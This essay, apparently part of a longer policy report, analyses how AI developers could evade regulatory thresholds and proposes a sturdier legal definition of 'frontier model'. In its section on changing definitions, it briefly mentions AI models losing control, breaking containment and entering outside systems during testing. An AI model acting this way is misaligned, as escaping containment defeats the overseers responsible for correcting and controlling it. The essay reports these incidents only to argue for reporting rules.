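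The law also caught many people whose money didn't pose the risk it was meant to address. In 2017 the inspector general for the IRS reviewed 278 structuring cases and found that the money came from legal sources in 91% of them. The IRS had seized money from one Michigan grocer who made frequent small deposits because his insurance covered only $10,000 of cash in the shop. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. An AI law can avoid much of this trouble by automatically counting training stages and affiliated companies together, and making motive relevant only to punishment.

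Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, forbids companies from dividing a service "through contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to get below the Act's size thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. In 2023 Apple told the European Commission that Safari was three browsers, one each for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone browser was large enough to meet the thresholds. The Commission replied that people use Safari for the same purpose on every device, and pointed to Apple's slogan, "Same Safari. Different device." It designated Safari as a single service that September.

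Safari had run on all three devices for years, so Apple had not split anything to escape the Act. The dispute was about how to count, and the Commission could settle it by looking at what people used the browser for, without proving that Apple was trying to circumvent the law. An AI law needs a similar test, because a developer could release a fast version and a slower, more careful version of one model and call them two models.

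### Presumptions that work in both directions

A company gains nothing by redesigning its product to stay just below a threshold if officials can include the product anyway. The Digital Markets Act gives the European Commission this power, and one of the first tests was Apple's operating system for iPads, which did not meet all of the Act's user thresholds. The Commission investigated for about eight months and designated it for regulation in April 2024, because it had eleven times the required number of business users and was close to the threshold for end users.

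The Commission can also decline to designate a service that meets the thresholds. In February 2024 it did so for Apple's iMessage and three Microsoft services, including the Bing search engine.

Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act use much the same design for general-purpose models, with a rebuttable presumption above 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission designates a model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model below the threshold, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* counts seven criteria that the Commission would then consider. A model whose training stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore still be designated if it matches larger models on benchmarks. The Commission has only been able to fine these providers since August 2026, so there is far less experience with this power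 than with its counterpart for platforms.

The main drawback is uncertainty. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that when a law's scope is unclear, some companies do more than the law requires out of caution and others break it by accident. Designation can also come too late, because a developer that learns of its duties after release cannot take precautions during training. Officials could reduce both problems by answering questions in advance. American importers, for example, can ask customs for a binding ruling on a product's classification before they ship it. An AI developer could get the same service if the law set a deadline for the answer.

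### Cost and compute as separate triggers

A law can set thresholds for both how much compute a model took and how much money the developer spent or earned. Whether this makes gaming harder depends on whether the law joins the two tests with "or" or "and", as the versions of California's SB 1047 showed. To avoid the law, a company has to stay below both thresholds if the law uses "or", but only one if it uses "and".

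SB 1047 protected its cost test against one kind of accounting trick. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the final version priced a training run at the average market rate for rented computing, regardless of what the developer had paid. A developer with a large discount from a business partner could not have used that discount to get below $100 million, although the developer made the estimate itself.

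The federal bills show how a badly chosen revenue test can exempt a company that should be covered. An earlier House draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in yearly revenue and classed those above $500 million as large, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* had objected that a laboratory with rich investors and nothing to sell could train frontier models without having to meet any requirements.

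The FRONTIER Act partly fixes this. Any developer above 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents, whatever its revenue. But a laboratory that spent $3 billion on AI and earned $40 million over 36 months would not meet the bill's revenue test for large developers, so it would not need a safety framework or a yearly audit.

The bill is better at preventing companies from using accounting changes to avoid the threshold. The U.S. House text counts AI spending whether a company expenses it immediately or spreads it over several years, and it recalculates the 36-month total on the first day of every month. California's law looks at the previous calendar year, so a company with sales near $500 million could postpone some December sales to January and stay below the threshold for another year. Moving one month's sales makes much less difference over 36 months.

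### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier laws should cover large AI developers, whatever models they train. They point out that developers now combine several models with other software, and that a system's abilities also depend on how much computing power it uses when it runs. A law based on the training of one model can miss both. American law has long regulated banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly.

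This approach removes most of the benefit of splitting a training run, moving compute to an uncounted stage or distilling a large model into a small one, because the company would still have the same duties. The approach also avoids arguments about which of several versions is "the model".

But companies can also manage their own size. From 2010, American banks with at least $50 billion in assets faced stricter supervision. New York Community Bancorp kept its assets just below that line for years, partly by selling loans. Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion in 2018. An AI company might put its research in a separate firm. Company-based rules therefore depend heavily on how they define affiliates, and the FRONTIER Act defines them badly.

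Company-based rules can also miss a small company with a dangerous model. If a firm with 30 employees distilled a rival's model for $5 million, a rule for big spenders would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want company-based rules to be the only AI regulation. A law could base the weight of a company's duties on its size while still having small developers' models tested.

### The dispute over 10^25

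In October 2026, a public argument began over whether a broad definition would hurt small firms. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had been showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the compute of the leading models, and that rich laboratories could bear the costs more easily than their smaller rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

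Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is no longer a large amount. On chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that much computation takes about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could afford.

But compute was only half of the test Anthropic had proposed. Its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 recommended covering developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (Anthropic, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called the draft bill "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If the bill keeps both halves, a start-up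 with $20 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would not be covered at any compute threshold.

Sacks's word "eventually" suggests a better argument, which is that the framework will cover more companies outside the frontier as AI spreads into ordinary software. The framework does not define revenue "derived" from AI. An accounting-software company that added AI features to all its products, earned $600 million a year from them and spent $14 million to train its own model would be covered, although it would be nowhere near the frontier. With a threshold of 10^26, it would have to spend about $140 million on a training run before the law applied, so the law would probably never cover it.

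Raising the threshold to 10^26 also has a drawback, because GPT-5 may well have been below it. Replacing the revenue test with a test of spending on AI development would be a better way to spare the accounting company, since a company is less likely to reach that level of spending by accident. The threshold could then stay at 10^25 and cover efficient models from the leading laboratories.

Supporters of stricter regulation attacked the bill for other reasons. Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad", and Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that it would override state laws while making it very hard for the federal government to stop a dangerous model, according to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino replied that Anthropic would revise the section on state laws. Neither objection concerned the compute threshold, but a company that is clearly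 covered can still benefit from weak enforcement.

### Several small steps

Tiers are another way to protect smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act has three, and *Congress moves at tech pace* predicts that only about five developers will reach the top tier.

In the notch model, tiers would reduce the water company's loss from gaming. The company faced one duty costing 8 for purchases above 100. Suppose the government replaced it with a duty costing 4 above 100 and another costing 4 above 150. The company would now shrink purchases up to 8.9 above either line, instead of up to 12.6 above one line. It would shrink more purchases, but by less on average, and its total loss from shrinking would fall by about 29%.

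The effect on relabelling is larger. Relabelling costs the company 5, so it was worth doing to avoid a duty costing 8 but not one costing 4. Between 100 and 150, the company would stop relabelling and comply. Well above 150, it would still relabel, because a single false label would let it escape both duties. Tiers therefore work best when the top tier has the strictest checks. They also complicate the law and give lawyers two thresholds to study instead of one.

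### Definitions that can change

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state to plan for changes to its thresholds, including a switch to a different metric if the current one stops working. SB 53 follows this advice only in part. The state reviews the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power in response to the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

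The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's compute threshold. Maldonado notes that the Act refers to "the most advanced models" and doesn't rely only on a fixed number. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. They would review the thresholds every two years and publish their reasons, and a change would take effect at least 180 days later.

The delay lets honest companies prepare. If officials could also lower the threshold, the delay would let other companies release a model early to avoid the new rule. A law can prevent this by applying the new threshold to models already in use, after a reasonable period. Frequent reviews also give companies more chances to lobby, and may leave a company planning a two-year project unsure which rules will apply at the end.

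American agencies need clear permission to make such changes. Since 2024, courts have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses this change and the courts' suspicion of agencies that claim major new powers without explicit authority. If a statute uses the term "foundation model" and an agency decides that it includes a group of cooperating agents, a developer who sues has a good chance of getting the decision overturned. The statute should therefore specify what the agency may change, and in which direction.

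Some gaps appear only after an incident. According to Pho, SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion because nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act treats any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, and Cimino said that Anthropic's draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems. The broader wording would bring officials many minor reports, since OpenAI alone recorded more than 80 losses of control during testing, but developers would no longer decide whether an event was serious enough to report. California may revise its own law. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that on 18 November the state published recommendations for new legislation on safety standards, continuing oversight and emergencies.

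### Registers and screening

A well-worded definition has little effect if nobody checks how companies apply it. A register of exemptions, such as the EU's register for high-risk systems, helps outsiders find doubtful claims, but it doesn't list companies that deny the law covers them at all.

Since 2010, the United States has required large corporations to list on their tax returns any doubtful tax positions for which they set money aside in case the authorities disagree. Erin Towery, an accounting researcher, found in 2017 that companies responded by setting aside less money, without claiming fewer tax benefits. They could do this because the duty to report depended on an accounting decision that they controlled.

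An AI register should therefore depend on something harder to change than a company's opinion of whether the rules cover it. For instance, the rules could require every developer that uses more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP to file its compute count, even if it believes its model is exempt. Filing would take little work because a developer of that size already tracks its computing bill.

Statistical screening can help choose which cases to examine. Banks use software to look for customers who repeatedly deposit slightly less than $10,000. There are too few frontier models for a bunching estimate, but few enough that an agency could ask about every model within 30% of the threshold. Screening would be more useful for the EU's high-risk systems, because there may be thousands of them. If one company claims an exemption for 90% of its hiring tools and similar companies do so for 20%, an authority has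 a good reason to look at that company first. The difference would not prove gaming, since the company might specialise in scheduling software.

### Audits that change the wrong behaviour

Audits can catch false labels that no histogram would reveal, but badly designed audits can encourage use of the more lightly regulated category. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) studied this in Chile, where public bodies could buy through open auctions or, in certain circumstances, directly from a supplier. The national auditor was more likely to audit bodies above certain cutoffs, so the paper compared bodies just above and just below them, using records of all purchases on the government's platform in 2011 and 2012.

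After an audit, public bodies used fewer auctions and more direct contracts, the opposite of what the government wanted. They justified more than half of the shift by calling the purchases emergencies. Fewer suppliers competed, and more contracts went to firms that had sold to the same body before. Prices rose for the products the researchers could compare. Total spending did not fall, and the bodies still bought the same kinds of products.

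The cause was the auditors' checklist, which had 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions and only four to seven for direct contracts. If an official has a 2% chance of making a mistake on any item, 53 checks will find at least one mistake 66% of the time, while five checks will find one about 10% of the time. Auditors did not apply every check in practice, but they still applied more than twice as many to auctions as to comparable direct contracts and detected twice as many infractions, so an honest official could learn from one audit that auctions were risky.

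Gerardino and colleagues also considered other explanations, such as audits taking so much time that officials fell behind and faced real emergencies. But officials said that audits hardly disrupted their work. Audited bodies also weren't safe from another audit soon afterwards. Formal punishments were rare, yet 73% of the officials surveyed said the overall consequences of an infraction were at least as bad as losing 5% of their income for a year. This supports the idea that officials worry more about blame than about fines.

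An AI regulator could easily repeat the mistake. If it audits only companies that call their systems high-risk, and uses a long checklist, it gives other companies a reason to avoid the label. It should also examine some companies that say the law doesn't cover them, and start every audit by checking the classification. It should treat a wrong label as more serious than a missing document in an otherwise accurate file.

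Who chooses the auditor also matters. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

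Anthropic's framework acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping" and suggests agencies might rate evaluators and assign them at random. Its draft bill would let companies pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result, and would require the evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, CNA reports. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found the bill "pretty reasonable" overall but criticised it for not requiring evaluators to be licensed. He expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price, and the Gujarat experiment suggests he is right. The FRONTIER Act would license the assessors of very large developers. It would revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

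### Whistleblowers and penalties

Insiders and competitors often know that a label is false before any regulator does. The American furniture chain Z Gallerie paid $15 million in 2016 to settle claims that it had avoided customs duties by describing Chinese bedroom furniture as furniture for other rooms. A person who sold furniture online had sued on the government's behalf, and received $2.4 million under a law that rewards such lawsuits. These rewards reduce the amount the state keeps and can attract weak claims.

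SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks and lets those employees sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who counts training compute, or an accountant who divides revenue between affiliates, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A better clause would protect anyone who reports a false classification.

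How a law counts violations matters more than the size of each fine. Suppose avoiding a law saves a company $10 million a year, and the state has a 10% chance of discovering the avoidance after a year. If the court imposes a single fine of $1 million, as it could under SB 53, the expected fine is $100,000. Rep. Lori Trahan's office summarises the FRONTIER Act's penalty as up to $1 million per violation *per day*. At the maximum rate, a year of violations could cost $365 million, so the expected fine would be $36.5 million.

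Such a penalty would be harsh for an honest mistake. Customs law addresses this by basing penalties on the degree of fault. An importer that misclassifies goods through negligence can owe up to twice the unpaid duty, while fraud can cost it the full value of the goods. If the importer reports a non-fraudulent mistake before an investigation starts, it normally pays only the duty and interest. AI laws could copy this system to give companies a reason to correct doubtful labels.

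Legislators also have to make misclassification punishable. Anthropic's framework would ban false statements about a company's compliance with its safety framework, its required evaluations and its required disclosures. A company that falsely says it is not covered might argue that nothing was "required" of it. Adding a sentence to ban false statements about whether the law applies would remove this argument. General laws against unfair business practices remain as a backstop.

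### A draft definition of "frontier model"

A legislator starting from the American laws might write:

> A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that its developer trained with more than 10^26 operations.

This is short and easy to read, but each of the four moves can defeat it:

| Move | What the company does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | One affiliate trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another adds 5 × 10^25 | Neither has used more than 10^26 |
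| Relabelling | The developer calls 3 × 10^25 of its 1.1 × 10^26 operations "data preparation" | It reports 8 × 10^25 |
| Redesign | It uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher that it never releases, and 5 × 10^24 to produce the student | The student seems to be far below the line |
| Narrowing the purpose | It sells a model that can answer questions on any subject as a "coding assistant" | It denies that the model is general-purpose |

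A revised version could read:

> (1) A frontier model is an AI model that can perform a wide range of tasks, whatever its stated purpose and with or without safeguards, and that took more than 10^25 operations to develop. (2) The count of operations includes all training and all generation of training data by the developer, its affiliates and its contractors, including the training of any model that supplied weights or data. It also includes the training of weights obtained from others, except weights that an unrelated company has published. (3) The agency may classify a model below the threshold as a frontier model if it matches frontier models in published tests of dangerous abilities. The agency must exempt a model above the threshold if the developer shows that the model lacks those abilities. (4) A developer whose count exceeds 3 × 10^24 must file the count and, if it considers the model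 exempt, its reasons. (5) The agency must review both numbers every year and may raise or lower them.

The first clause covers the coding assistant because it depends on what the model can do. The second clause prevents the splitting, relabelling and redesign in the table because all the operations count towards one total. The phrase about safeguards adapts an idea from the Biden order, whose broad definition covered models even if they had safeguards meant to block dangerous uses. Without that phrase, a developer could train a model to refuse every question except those about code and argue that it was no longer general.

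The second clause also avoids a loophole in the FRONTIER Act. California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts "other material modifications" to a model. The federal bill instead counts any "other substantial modification", which it defines elsewhere as a significant change in how a frontier model is *deployed*. A developer could argue that adding parameters to a half-trained model does not count, because this changes how the model is built and the model may not yet be a frontier model.

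The revised definition also has to avoid burdening ordinary companies. A start-up that trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens uses 1.2 × 10^23 operations, too few to require a filing. A university that adapts a published model does not have to count the original training. The second clause counts only teacher models trained by the developer's own group. If it also counted other companies' models, a start-up that trained on a few thousand answers from a leading chatbot would become a frontier developer. The accounting company would be covered, but it could show that its model lacks dangerous abilities. If it could not show this, a separate test of its AI spending could put it in the lightest tier.

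Some models would still escape coverage. A company could distil a rival's model with 2 × 10^24 operations and stay below both the main threshold and the filing threshold, so the agency might not know the model existed. A developer might also train five versions of a model, release the best and leave the other four out of its compute count because they supplied neither weights nor data. If each version took 4 × 10^24 operations, the developer would have to file, but the model would be covered only if the agency tested and added it.

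The definition also misses a model that becomes dangerous because someone runs thousands of copies together, which is the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted company-based rules to solve. It leaves out specialised biological models because they cannot perform a wide range of tasks. A legislature that worries about them needs a second definition with its own threshold, as the Biden order had. A developer that lies about its count will escape the definition until an employee reports it or an auditor compares the figure with the computing records.
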